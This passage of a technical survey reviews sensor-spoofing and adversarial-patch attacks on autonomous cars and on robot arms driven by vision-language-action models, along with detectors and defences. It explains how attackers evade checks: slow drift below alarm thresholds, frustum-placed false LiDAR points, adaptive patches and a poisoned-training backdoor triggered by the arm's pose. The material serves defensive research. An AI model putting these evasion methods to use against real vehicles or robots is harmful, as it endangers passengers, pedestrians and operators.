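Poor calibration can cause continuous alarms. If a camera has turned 1 degree relative to the LiDAR, it misplaces objects 40 metres away by 0.7 metres, or seven times the sideways error in the example. Engineers can find such faults by recording residuals during normal driving. A residual that grows with distance suggests a wrong angle, one that grows with speed suggests a timing error, and a constant one suggests a wrong mounting position.

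Sensors also disagree when they are working and well calibrated. A LiDAR on the roof may detect a pedestrian behind a parked car that blocks the camera's view. Its pulses can pass through a shop window and return from the wall inside, or bounce off the glass and make an object appear where there is none. Raindrops can return early echoes to the LiDAR and blur the camera's image. A camera may recognise a lorry so far away that the LiDAR gets only a few points from it.

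The software should therefore compare sensors only where both could have measured the object, and expect larger errors in bad weather. Both allowances help an attacker. A false object placed where the camera's view is blocked avoids the comparison, and doubling the camera's expected error to 2 metres raises the largest accepted difference from 3.3 to 6.6 metres.

### Using the image as the reference

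A camera image has enough detail to check several other sensors. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test a car's reported position and motion and its list of obstacles. The software finds keypoints (distinctive spots such as corners and edges) in each frame and works out their 3D positions from how they shift between frames. It then predicts where each point should appear next and matches the predictions to the keypoints in the new image. An optimiser adjusts the estimated position to best fit the matches, and the average remaining mismatch is the error score.

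The alarm rule depends on the attack:

| False information | What PhyScout compares with the image | When it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The car's position jumps | The change in position over ten frames | The change exceeds 20, but the image error stays normal |
| The car's position drifts | Keypoints predicted from the reported motion | The error exceeds 40 |
| An obstacle appears | Keypoints in its box, placed at the reported distance | The error exceeds 10 |
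| A known obstacle disappears | Keypoints from its last box, moved to where it should be now | The error stays below 10, so the object is still there |
| An obstacle's label changes | Keypoints in its box | The error stays below 10, so the object has not changed |

PhyScout can also detect some adversarial patches, although they affect the camera it uses as its reference. This works because a patch that fools the detection model leaves most keypoints where they were. However, the rule for hidden objects needs an earlier box, so PhyScout cannot detect a patch that hides an object from the start.

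Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout with Baidu's Apollo in CARLA, a driving simulator. They altered Apollo's position and obstacle data directly instead of forging physical signals. PhyScout detected every type of attack. When they shifted the car's position sideways by 0.2 metres per frame, for example, the error rose to 132. Detection took 55 to 75 milliseconds, while Apollo needed 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a control command. PhyScout used about 8% of the processor's capacity while driving and needed no graphics card. The results probably overstate its accuracy, because the team chose the thresholds by running the same kinds of attack.

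The team also drove a small ground robot at 1 metre per second towards printed stop signs, starting 5 metres away. The signs were set at 0, 30 or 45 degrees, and some carried an adversarial pattern. PhyScout detected 100% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. However, the trials as described included at most 60 runs with normal signs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%.

To test adaptive attacks, the team moved keypoints in a recorded street scene and found that an attacker would have to alter more than 62% of them to raise the error enough. Patches of up to 96 by 96 pixels, optimised to raise the error, did not push it above 5. Raising the error could cause a false alarm or stop PhyScout from reporting a missing object, which it does only when the error is low. An attacker who invents an obstacle or shifts the car's position needs to keep the error low instead, which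 the team did not test.

A newer method, described by Xu, Deng and Zhang in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, extends the approach from cars to other robots. It builds on visual odometry, which estimates a robot's motion from successive images. To check the robot's position and motion, the software compares all keypoints in selected frames. To check the obstacle data, it compares the keypoints inside each object's bounding box in every frame. The method covers attacks that produce false motion data, false positions, hidden obstacles and wrong labels.

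The tests again used Apollo and CARLA, with ten simulations for each combination of attack and conditions. The detector caught 99.5% of attacks without fog and none in fog, where the object detector and the keypoint extraction both worked badly. Two rival detectors, each built for one type of attack, also caught no attacks in fog. Detection took less than 100 milliseconds. The paper reports false alarms on motorways but doesn't give their rate. At high speed, the software found fewer stable keypoints and matched some of them wrongly.

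Tests using adversarial patches and a real ground robot showed the expected error patterns for hidden obstacles and wrong labels, but the paper gives no detection rate for these tests. A robot using either method should count its usable keypoints and report the check as unavailable when there are too few. Otherwise its operator could think that no alarm in fog means the robot is safe.

### Checking a LiDAR position against motion sensors

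A robot can use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) to work out its position by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones while building a map. The D-SLAMSpoof attack disrupts this matching with a false wall that moves towards or away from the robot. In simulations by Nagata and colleagues, it caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a false wall that stayed still. In indoor tests with a real LiDAR, the attack succeeded almost every time against three SLAM programs.

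Two of those programs already fused LiDAR with inertial data. The team's defence, ISD-SLAM, uses motion data differently, by keeping a separate estimate that the LiDAR cannot influence. It calculates the robot's movement from inertial and wheel sensors alone, which is called dead reckoning, and compares this with the SLAM result. The score is

D = w_o E_o + w_s E_s

where E_o measures the disagreement in direction and E_s the disagreement in speed. The two weights add up to 1. Nagata and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the weights and the alarm threshold on one simulated course, then tested them on others.

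When D passes the threshold, the robot discards the SLAM position and navigates by dead reckoning. After the attack, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one, assuming it moved at constant velocity in between.

On two simulated validation courses, ISD-SLAM had a detection rate (recall) of 97% and a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of its alarms were correct. Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the false alarm rate. With equal numbers of attacked and normal readings, these figures would imply a false alarm rate of about 4%. At that same rate, if only one reading in 1,000 were under attack, about 98% of alarms would be false.

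In Nagata and colleagues' graph, position error rises sharply without the defence and much less with it, but the paper gives no average error in metres. That figure matters because, according to an analysis they cite, an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, and 0.74 metres can do so on a motorway. With an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error from dead reckoning reaches 0.29 metres in about 7.6 seconds. Wheel sensors can extend that time, but the car should still use that time to slow down or stop. Nagata and colleagues tested the defence only in simulation, and they say that good weights are hard to choose for an unknown route.

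### Drifting below the threshold

An attacker who forges the readings of two sensors can make them agree. Khan (2026) did this with simulated camera and LiDAR data in *Cross-Modal Phantom*. Forging one sensor can also be enough to get past a check that compares sensors, if the forged readings drift slowly.

In the camera and LiDAR example, a forged offset of 3 metres would trigger an alarm in about 38% of readings, because normal noise often pushes the difference past the 3.3-metre threshold. An offset of 1 metre would trigger one in about 1.1% of readings, compared with 0.1% without an attack. An attacker who starts near zero and slowly increases the offset to 1 metre would rarely cause an alarm.

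Averaging the residuals makes a persistent offset easier to detect. Over 100 independent readings, the random error of the average falls to 0.1 metres, so an offset of 1 metre is 10 standard deviations. But averaging does not remove calibration errors. If the two sensors normally disagree by a constant 0.5 metres, an attacker can hide an offset of about that size indefinitely.

Drift is more dangerous when the check compares speeds instead of positions. If a check tolerates a speed difference of 0.2 metres per second, an attacker can shift the robot's position by 0.1 metres per second without triggering an alarm, which adds up to 6 metres in a minute. Comparing total distance travelled would reveal a large shift only if the reference were accurate enough, and wheel sensors with a 1% error would be off by 6 metres after 600 metres. A landmark at a known position, observed by a sensor the attacker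 cannot reach, would provide a reference that does not drift.

A reference updated with data from the forged sensor gives even less protection. Trackers often use a residual test to decide whether a new detection belongs to an existing track, so an attacker can pull a track away gradually, as FusionRipper does with a fused position.

### The frustum attack

The frustum attack, which places false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a real car, works because an ordinary camera measures distance poorly. If software estimates a car's distance from its height in the image, a 10% error in the car's assumed height causes a 10% error in distance, or 4 metres at 40 metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 2-pixel error in the car's sideways position is only 8 centimetres at that distance.

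Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues introduced the frustum attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which they presented at a security conference in 2022. The attack is named after the region of space that matches the car's box in the image. This region is a frustum, a pyramid without its tip. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but nothing about the victim's software.

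Ordinary LiDAR spoofing, which ignores the camera, generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four camera-LiDAR models tested. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. The frustum attack, by contrast, worked against all eight systems studied, three that used only LiDAR and five that also used a camera.

For seven of the systems, the team simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI scenes, with 2 to 200 false points at different distances. For nearly 100% of cars 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of point count and distance created a false object. This is the share of cars open to attack, not the success rate of a single attempt. Using more than 60 points raised success little, and the average minimum needed was usually below 20. In one case, 20 points placed 7 metres behind a real car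 made the detector report a car there and miss the real one, which had 238 points.

The two existing defences tested missed most of the successful attacks. CARLO, which checks for laser pulses that seem to pass through a solid object, let through at least 92% of them on each model. Shadow-Catcher, which examines the empty area behind an object, let through 58 to 91% and rejected most real objects. The team did not test a third defence, LIFE, which compares camera and LiDAR data directly, but argued that it would fail because it makes the comparison in the image.

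When combined with drift, the attack also got past a tracker's residual test, which used the score g with a 99% threshold. In a simulated motorway scene, five forged detections over one second made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up. At a simulated junction, the tracker accepted eight of ten forged detections in two seconds and predicted a collision just over a second later. The team also edited recorded sensor data and fed it to Apollo, which braked hard for a false object.

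The physical evidence is weaker because the LiDAR and the attack laser were both stationary, and the LiDAR was a Velodyne VLP-16, which lacks the random timing and pulse fingerprinting that make false points harder to place. The team could move the false points steadily towards or away from a real car, but did not show that they could aim the laser at a moving victim. Sato and colleagues later did so with other attacks.

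### Getting a better measurement of distance

In Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), an article about the attack, the team proposes using stereo cameras. Two cameras a distance B apart measure an object's distance from the shift in its position between their images. If the error in that shift is σ_p pixels, the distance error at Z metres is approximately

σ_Z = Z² σ_p / (f B)

The table shows the largest difference from a LiDAR reading that would still pass the 0.1% threshold. It assumes a 10% distance error for the single camera, and a stereo pair with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a spacing of 0.5 metres and an error of 0.5 pixels.

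| Distance to object | Single camera | Stereo cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 6.6 m | 1.4 m |
| 40 m | 13.2 m | 5.3 m |
| 80 m | 26.3 m | 21.1 m |

Stereo is a large improvement at 20 metres but only a small one at 80, so it would help most against false objects close enough to cause immediate braking. Full protection would require several pairs of cameras around the car. Hallyburton said in the article that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether LiDAR and stereo data agree, or what to do if they do not.

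The article also suggests having nearby cars share data, since a laser is unlikely to deceive many of them at once. Each car would then have to know the others' positions accurately and decide whether to trust them.

A later study, *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), offers a remedy that needs no new sensors. It uses a neural network to estimate objects' 3D positions from a single camera. The camera and LiDAR tracks are built separately before being combined, so a LiDAR object has to match the camera's estimate in distance as well as direction. Across five LiDAR attacks, this reduced safety-critical incidents to under 5%. A separate monitor for sensor disagreement cut the success rate of attacks that add fake objects to under 20%.

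In that study, malicious hardware or software inside the LiDAR changed its data without advance information about where objects were. An attacker watching the road would have more information and, if they also knew the defence, could keep a false object within the camera's distance error, which is still several metres for a car 40 metres away.

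## Checking a robot arm's camera against its joint sensors

A robot arm often has no LiDAR to compare with its camera, but encoders in its joints measure its position without relying on the image. Software can use the encoder readings to predict where the arm should appear in the image, and raise an alarm if the VLA model's image features indicate a different position. This is a residual test with the joint sensors as the reference. It can detect some printed patches, which coded light cannot do.

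### Why one patch can spoil many tasks

Developers can build a robot's controller by fine-tuning a public VLA model such as OpenVLA. An attacker can then use the public model to design an adversarial patch that works against the fine-tuned copies, without knowing their tasks or training data.

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that patches carry over between tasks because in every task the model has to find its own arm in the image before it can work out how to move it towards an object. Their patch weakens the image features of the real arm and imitates an arm. They designed it on one version of OpenVLA and tested it in simulation on 11 other models from three families, with the patch covering 5% of the image. Tasks failed 62% of the time on average, compared with 13% without the patch.

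That average covers large differences between models. The other OpenVLA versions failed almost every time and the UniVLA models 25 to 100% of the time, but the CronusVLA models failed only 12 to 28% of the time, compared with 4 to 14% without the patch. One patch can therefore make many tasks fail, but it does not work on every model.

Patches that earlier researchers had optimised only to cause wrong movements also came to look like arm joints, which supports the explanation. Even an ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA version from 16% to 66%, but had much less effect on the other two model families.

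### Patches, lasers and sound against real arms

Printed patches also work outside simulation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, put an 18-centimetre-square patch in the workspace of an arm running OpenVLA. Over 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Designing the patch requires only the opening frames of a task. In simulation, simple image processing barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 81% without a defence to 80% with blurring and 79% with JPEG compression.

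*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested spoofing instead of patches, attacking the cameras and microphone of a Franka arm that was moving blocks. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded with each of four VLA models.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinds the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laser adds coloured stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
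| Projector adds a false image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic interference adds coloured stripes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic interference scrambles the image layout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blurs the image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ultrasound drowns out the spoken instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Laser or ultrasound adds a false instruction | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The ultrasound blurs the image by disturbing the motion sensor that stabilises the camera, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened.

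A model that withstands simulated light may still fail under a real projector. Under the strongest projection that Lu, Chen and colleagues simulated, π0 still completed 77 to 98% of tasks, depending on the task suite, but with a real projector it completed one in ten. The team considers the real results consistent with the simulations, though the gap is wide for some attacks. They had fine-tuned the models for the real arm on only an hour of recordings, which may have made them more fragile.

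Their proposed defence is adversarial training, in which 30% of the training data contains simulated camera attacks. Against medium-strength ultrasound blur, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from almost zero to between 46 and 67% in three task suites, and to 8% in the suite of long tasks. It hardly helped OpenVLA against projected images. On normal tasks, it lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 3 percentage points, and the other models' rates by less on average. The team tested the trained models only in simulation and only against the six kinds of camera attack used in training, so it is unknown whether the defence works against other kinds. The training did not cover the microphone attacks.

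### Predicting where the arm should appear

In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) noticed that adversarial patches which work across tasks all disturb the image features of the arm. Some create arm-like features where there is no arm, and others suppress the real arm's features. Their check looks for this disturbance, so it needs no attack examples and no retraining of the VLA model.

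The check first uses forward kinematics to calculate the positions of the wrist, palm and gripper from the joint angles. For example, if an arm has links of 0.4 and 0.3 metres, with the first rising at 30 degrees and the second level, the end of the arm is 0.65 metres out and 0.2 metres up from the first joint.

The software takes surface points for these parts from the manufacturer's 3D model and projects them onto the image, using the camera's known position, direction and focal length. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of cells, and every cell that contains a projected point belongs to the expected arm region.

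### Finding the arm in the image features

For each cell k, the encoder produces a list of numbers, z_k, that describes what the cell shows. Wang, Li and Xu took 1,000 normal frames from each task suite and calculated the mean μ_R and covariance Σ_R of these features in the cells that contained the arm. They did the same for the background, which gave μ_B and Σ_B. The distance of a new cell from the typical arm features is

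D_R(z_k) = (z_k − μ_R)ᵀ Σ_R⁻¹ (z_k − μ_R)

and D_B(z_k) is the same formula with the background values. The robot-likeness score is the difference between the two:

R_k = D_B(z_k) − D_R(z_k)

A cell at a distance of 90 from the background and 40 from the arm scores 90 − 40 = 50, which means it looks more like the arm. The score includes the distance to the background because features from all over the image become similar in the deeper layers of some encoders, so the distance to the arm alone would not separate arm cells from background cells.

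The software then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_k = exp(R_k / T) / Σ_j exp(R_j / T)

A smaller T concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring cells. The weights form a map of where the model's features place the arm.

### The alarm score

If d_k is the distance from cell k to the nearest cell in the expected arm region, the alarm score is

D = √(Σ_k w_k d_k²)

Cells inside the region have d_k = 0 and add nothing. If a patch 8 cells away from the arm attracts 10% of the weight and the rest falls on the arm, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or 2.5 cells. If the patch attracts 60%, the score rises to 6.2. A patch one cell away that attracts 60% gives a score of only 0.8, so patches close to the arm are harder to detect.

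Wang, Li and Xu tested this by moving each patch to 50 positions. When patches were one to three cells from the arm, the AUROC was still at least 0.90 for every attack and task suite. The test did not include a patch stuck on the gripper itself, which would lie inside the expected region and add nothing to the score.

### Masking the suspect regions

After an alarm, the software looks for the parts of the image that contribute most to the score, D. It calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change D, and averages the result over 16 copies of the image with random noise added. The real arm also affects D strongly, so the software excludes the region where it expects the arm to be and ranks the remaining cells.

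The software blocks cells from the encoder's attention, the mechanism by which each cell draws information from the others, starting with the highest-ranked cell. The image stays the same, but a blocked cell can no longer influence the others. The software recalculates D after each step and stops when D falls below the alarm threshold or when it has blocked a set maximum number of cells. The published procedure moves the arm in either case. A cautious designer would stop the arm if D were still above the threshold after the maximum number of cells had been blocked.

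Masking only after an alarm preserves useful information in normal images. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) supports this choice with a different method, which suppresses an internal feature linked to patches. Suppressing the feature only during detected attacks improved task success, but suppressing it continuously made task success substantially worse.

### Results in simulation

Wang, Li and Xu tested the check on OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks each. The suites vary the arrangement of objects, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. They used seven kinds of patch on OpenVLA and three on π0, plus a phantom-arm attack that adds a picture of a second robot arm to the scene. For each attack and suite, they compared 280 normal frames with 280 attacked ones.

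Averaged over the four suites, the AUROC ranged from 0.950 to 0.999, depending on the attack and model. The phantom arm was the hardest to detect, at 0.974 on OpenVLA and 0.950 on π0. Four of the five detectors that use only the image scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on this attack, close to chance, because a natural-looking arm has none of the odd textures or patterns they look for. The fifth, Deep kNN, which flags features unlike those in normal images, scored 0.78 on OpenVLA and 0.71 on π0.

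Against ordinary patches, however, Deep kNN nearly matched the new check with OpenVLA and did slightly better than it with π0. The joint sensors therefore help most when the false arm looks natural.

To set an alarm threshold, the team added random noise patches to normal images and kept the alarm rate on them below 5%. The check then detected 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. An arm that ran the check five times a second at 1.7% would raise a false alarm about every 12 seconds, if the errors were independent. That rate would be far too high if every alarm stopped the arm, but it is tolerable when an alarm only blocks a few cells. In the tests, the defence changed success on normal tasks by at most 3 percentage points.

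The attacks cut OpenVLA's success rate from its normal 53–78% to 10% or less in every suite. With the defence, it recovered to 58–75% in the three suites of shorter tasks and 40–51% in the suite of long tasks. On π0, the VLA-Hijack patch reduced the success rate to 8–40%, and the defence restored it to 82–97%, about the normal level. The check still worked without recalibration when the lighting and background changed, with an AUROC of at least 0.905 for every attack and suite.

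### Results on a real arm

In the physical test, a WidowX arm running OpenVLA had to pick up a yellow toy duck and put it in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an adversarial patch in view and 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them.

This is good evidence that the method works with real joint readings and a real camera, but it covers only one task and one type of patch. Even with 20 detections out of 20, the true detection rate could be as low as about 86%. The team reports no false alarm rate for the real arm, where calibration errors are more likely than in a simulator.

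### Attacks designed to evade the check

Wang, Li and Xu also tried two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA, both in the simulated suite that varies the arrangement of objects. Each started from a patch optimised to push the arm's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. The first added a penalty for changing the features of the real arm. The second modelled an attacker with full knowledge of the check and added the alarm score as a penalty.

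In both attacks, a patch trained with a small penalty still made tasks fail, but the check detected it. A large penalty made the patch harder to detect but left it little more harmful than random noise. Much of the damage from this type of patch seems to come from disturbing the arm's features, so an attacker cannot easily remove the disturbance without also reducing the damage.

The trade-off may not hold for an attacker with a different aim. For example, a patch that makes the model confuse two objects does not need to disturb the arm's features.

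### Attacks that can pass

In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), one such patch, printed and placed on a wall, made a real arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials. The model may still locate its arm correctly during such an attack, which would keep the alarm score low. Wang, Han and colleagues' printed patch also draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction. Nobody has reported testing the consistency check against either patch.

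Wang, Li and Xu accept this limit, but expect attacks on task objects to transfer less well because the attacker may need to know the task. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) casts some doubt on this, as it describes a single patch, placed according to the task objects, that worked across four task suites and several robot models. That patch may also disturb the arm's features, which other patches did without being designed to, so it would be a useful next test of this check.

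The joint readings must also be trustworthy. An attacker who could change them might move the expected arm region onto the patch, and the software would then leave the patch unmasked. An attack can also use genuine readings. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes *State Backdoor* (2026), in which an attacker poisons the model's training so that a particular starting pose of the arm triggers the wrong action. The check does not detect this attack because the camera and joint sensors still agree.

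If someone knocks the camera out of position, the check can raise an alarm without an attack. With a focal length of 200 pixels and cells 14 pixels wide, turning the camera by 3 degrees moves the arm about 10 pixels in the image, less than one cell, while turning it by 9 degrees moves the arm about 32 pixels, more than two cells. In simulation, the check separated shifted views from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 at 3 degrees and 0.94 to 0.98 at 5 to 9 degrees. The check can therefore also test calibration, but after an alarm an operator should inspect the camera mounting before looking for an attacker.

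Wrist cameras need to be evaluated separately because they see little of the arm except the gripper. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that an adversarial object reduced success by 16 to 21% when seen by wrist cameras, compared with 12 to 15% for a camera above the table. The check has also not been tested against the spoofing attacks in *Phantom Menace*. A laser that blinds the camera would probably raise an alarm because it erases the arm's features from the image, but masking could not recover the lost image. The check would not detect a false voice command.

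### Certified masking and protective training

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the patch shows. Its software uses a set of overlapping masks, placed so that at least one must hide any patch up to a certain size. It applies one mask to the image, computes the arm's movement, and then recomputes the movement with each of the other masks added in turn. If the movement stays nearly the same every time, the software accepts it. Because at least one of the masks must have hidden the patch, the accepted movement is close to one that the patch could not have influenced.

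Unlike the consistency check, this defence also covers patches aimed at task objects. But its guarantee fails if the patch appears larger in the camera image than the assumed size, which was 38 by 38 pixels in some of the tests. An attacker can cause this by printing a bigger patch. The guarantee is also only that the movement will be consistent, and it can still be wrong if the masks hide the object the arm needs.

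The method is also slow. With 64 masks, it runs the VLA model at least 65 times per decision, and more than 4,000 times in the worst case. Lu, Peng and colleagues also set their tolerance so strictly that up to half of normal task runs could fail certification. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but allow larger differences in movement.

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) avoids the extra computation by retraining the vision encoder. A copy of the model learns to attend to the same places in images with patches as the original model does in clean images. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 26% of tasks after this training, even against patches redesigned to beat it, compared with 100% without the training and 23% with no attack.

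The table shows success rates on real arms. The arms, tasks and patches differ from row to row, so the recovery within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

| Defence | Trials per condition | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-proprioceptive consistency | 20 | 95% | 25% | 80% |
| CertVLA | 10 | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| VLAGuard | 500 | 71.6% | 23.0% | 67.4% |

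CertVLA's improvement was only two extra successes in ten trials, which could easily be chance, and only three of the ten runs were both successful and certified. VLAGuard has by far the strongest physical evidence and adds no delay, but its training needs examples of attacks, and it raises no alarm, so an operator would not learn that someone had put up a patch. The consistency check could supply that alarm, but an engineer would first have to recalculate the typical arm and background values because VLAGuard's training changes the encoder's features.

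## Checking LiDAR objects against earlier scans

A robot arm can check its camera against its joint readings. A car has no internal measurement of the traffic around it, but it can compare each LiDAR scan with earlier ones. A real object usually appears in those earlier scans too, while an injected object often appears suddenly when the attacker switches on the laser. A temporal consistency check looks for LiDAR objects that are missing from the earlier scans.

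### An object with no past

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and its LiDAR scans ten times a second. A new scan shows a stationary car 6 metres ahead. If that car is real, the previous scan should show it at 7 metres, and the scan from one second ago should show it at 16 metres. If those scans show only empty road, the object is suspicious.

The software can also calculate how fast a real object would have had to move to get there unseen. If s is the distance from the object to the nearest place that the LiDAR could not see in the previous scan, and Δt is the time between scans, the minimum speed is

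v = s / Δt

If the nearest hidden place is 4 metres away, the car must have moved at 40 metres per second, or 144 km/h, which is implausible on a city street.

Now suppose a hedge hides a driveway right next to the same spot. The distance s is almost zero, so a car pulling out also has no history but still passes the speed test. An attacker could get the same result by placing a false car beside the hedge. The check therefore has to record which space the LiDAR found empty and which was hidden from it. An object that appears in space known to be empty is strong evidence of an attack or a fault, but one that emerges from behind a hedge is not.

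### Occlusion and shadow tests

Before researchers compared scans over time, they looked for physical contradictions within a single scan. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) noticed that 60 false points could make a detector report a car just ahead, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. Detectors learn that a car partly hidden behind another returns few points, but they do not check whether anything is hiding it.

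Their defence, CARLO, makes that check in two ways. The fast test counts the laser pulses that seem to pass through the detected car:

g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the directions that the box covers)

If 2,000 pulses cross the box and the attacker forges 60 of the returns, the other 1,940 come from the road and buildings behind it, so g, the share of returns from behind the box, is 97%. A real car blocks most of the pulses. For unclear cases, a slower test divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and uses the pulses' paths to calculate how much of the box is empty. The two tests together took about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

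On KITTI scans, CARLO reduced the attack's success rate from more than 95% to below 9.5% at the attacker's full strength. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were false, and all the real cars it rejected were at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that shrank the detected box to reduce the empty space inside it, but the attack failed.

The shadow test uses the ground behind an object. If a LiDAR is mounted at height H, an object of height h at distance d hides a strip of flat ground behind it with length

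L = d h / (H − h)

A car 1.5 metres high and 6 metres from a LiDAR mounted 1.9 metres above the ground should hide 22.5 metres of ground behind it. A sparse false car leaves most of that ground visible. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy on KITTI, for pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles.

Both tests work best when the attacker can forge only a few points. Sun and colleagues assumed a limit of 200, but *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes using electromagnetic interference to inject more than 16,000 points into a VLP-16's data. A false car with enough points to fill its outline would leave few pulses passing through it and would cast a convincing shadow. The placement of the points also matters, since most of the successful frustum attacks got past both tests.

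### Predicting where objects should be

3D-TC2, a method from 2021, checks detected objects against earlier scans. It converts those scans into a grid map of the scene viewed from above and predicts where the contents of each cell will move. It then compares the prediction with the boxes that the object detector draws in the new scan, and raises an alarm if the detector reports a car where the prediction has none. The first prototype detected more than 98% of attacks that inserted a fake car, and it could process 41 scans a second.

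Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) later tested 3D-TC2 on smaller objects in *ADoPT* and found much worse results. With one object detector, it caught 57% of false pedestrians and 95% of false cyclists, and with another it caught fewer than half of either. They attribute this to its dependence on boxes. Detectors often miss small objects or draw loose boxes around them, which gives the check bad data to work from.

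The prediction also has to be more accurate for small objects. If each cell is 25 centimetres wide, a car is about 18 cells long and a pedestrian covers about two cells in each direction. A prediction that is wrong by two cells still overlaps most of the car but misses the pedestrian completely.

### Comparing clusters of points

ADoPT avoids the object detector and works on the points themselves. It first estimates how every point moved from one scan to the next. A small neural network finds this motion by minimising

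L = α L_chamfer + β L_coherence

The first term measures the distance from each moved point to its nearest neighbour in the next scan, and from each point in that scan to its nearest moved point. The second term penalises differences in direction of motion between neighbouring points in the same cluster. Without it, false points could pull the estimated motion of real objects towards themselves. The network does this for each new pair of scans, so it needs no training data.

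The software then moves the points from the last ten scans to where they should be now, adds the new scan, and groups nearby points into clusters. It discards any cluster that contains old points. The remaining clusters consist only of new points and may be false objects. Their combined score averaged 35.3 in attacked scans and 4.3 in normal ones, and the alarm threshold was 15. A standard measure of distance between point clouds averaged 0.13 in attacked scans and 0.11 in normal ones, which is too close to set a useful threshold.

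Cho and colleagues compared three methods on nuScenes data. Dense attacks used up to 200 false points and sparse ones up to 64. The object detectors PointPillars and SECOND supplied 3D-TC2 with boxes.

| Result | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense false cars detected | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Dense false cyclists detected | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 98.3% |
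| Dense false pedestrians detected | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 95.2% |
| False alarms in the dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
| Sparse false cars detected | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| False alarms in the sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

ADoPT's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better detection of small objects. For cars, 3D-TC2 was about as good as ADoPT at detection when it had the right object detector. CARLO did little better than chance, far worse than on KITTI. This may be partly because Cho and colleagues scored whole scans rather than individual objects. If a check wrongly rejects 3% of real objects, a scan with 20 of them has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

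ADoPT's results in the table are probably too favourable as well. The dense test used only ten driving scenes, and the team chose the clustering settings that best balanced detections against false alarms. It also used different settings for dense and sparse attacks, but nobody would know in advance which kind of attack a car on the road would face.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to decide, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 metres. Merging nearby points cut this to 0.7 seconds, or 12 metres, but kept only about 87% of the original accuracy. ADoPT also missed false objects that touched real ones, because its clustering merged them. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. But if a false object makes a parked car appear to extend into the lane, an approaching car could still brake or swerve.

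### How much history to keep

ADoPT performed about equally well with 2 to 15 earlier scans, and worse with more. The best number of scans depends on what they are used for.

A very short scan history causes false alarms when something briefly blocks the LiDAR's view. If a cyclist passes behind a parked van for 0.8 seconds, a two-scan history no longer includes the cyclist when they reappear, but a ten-scan history does.

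Errors in the estimated motion accumulate over a long history of scans. If the estimate of a car's speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second, its predicted position is off by 5 centimetres after one scan and by 1 metre after 20. The old points therefore spread out, and some may land on a false object. Because ADoPT discards any cluster that contains an old point, one stray point can be enough to make a false object seem to have been present in earlier scans.

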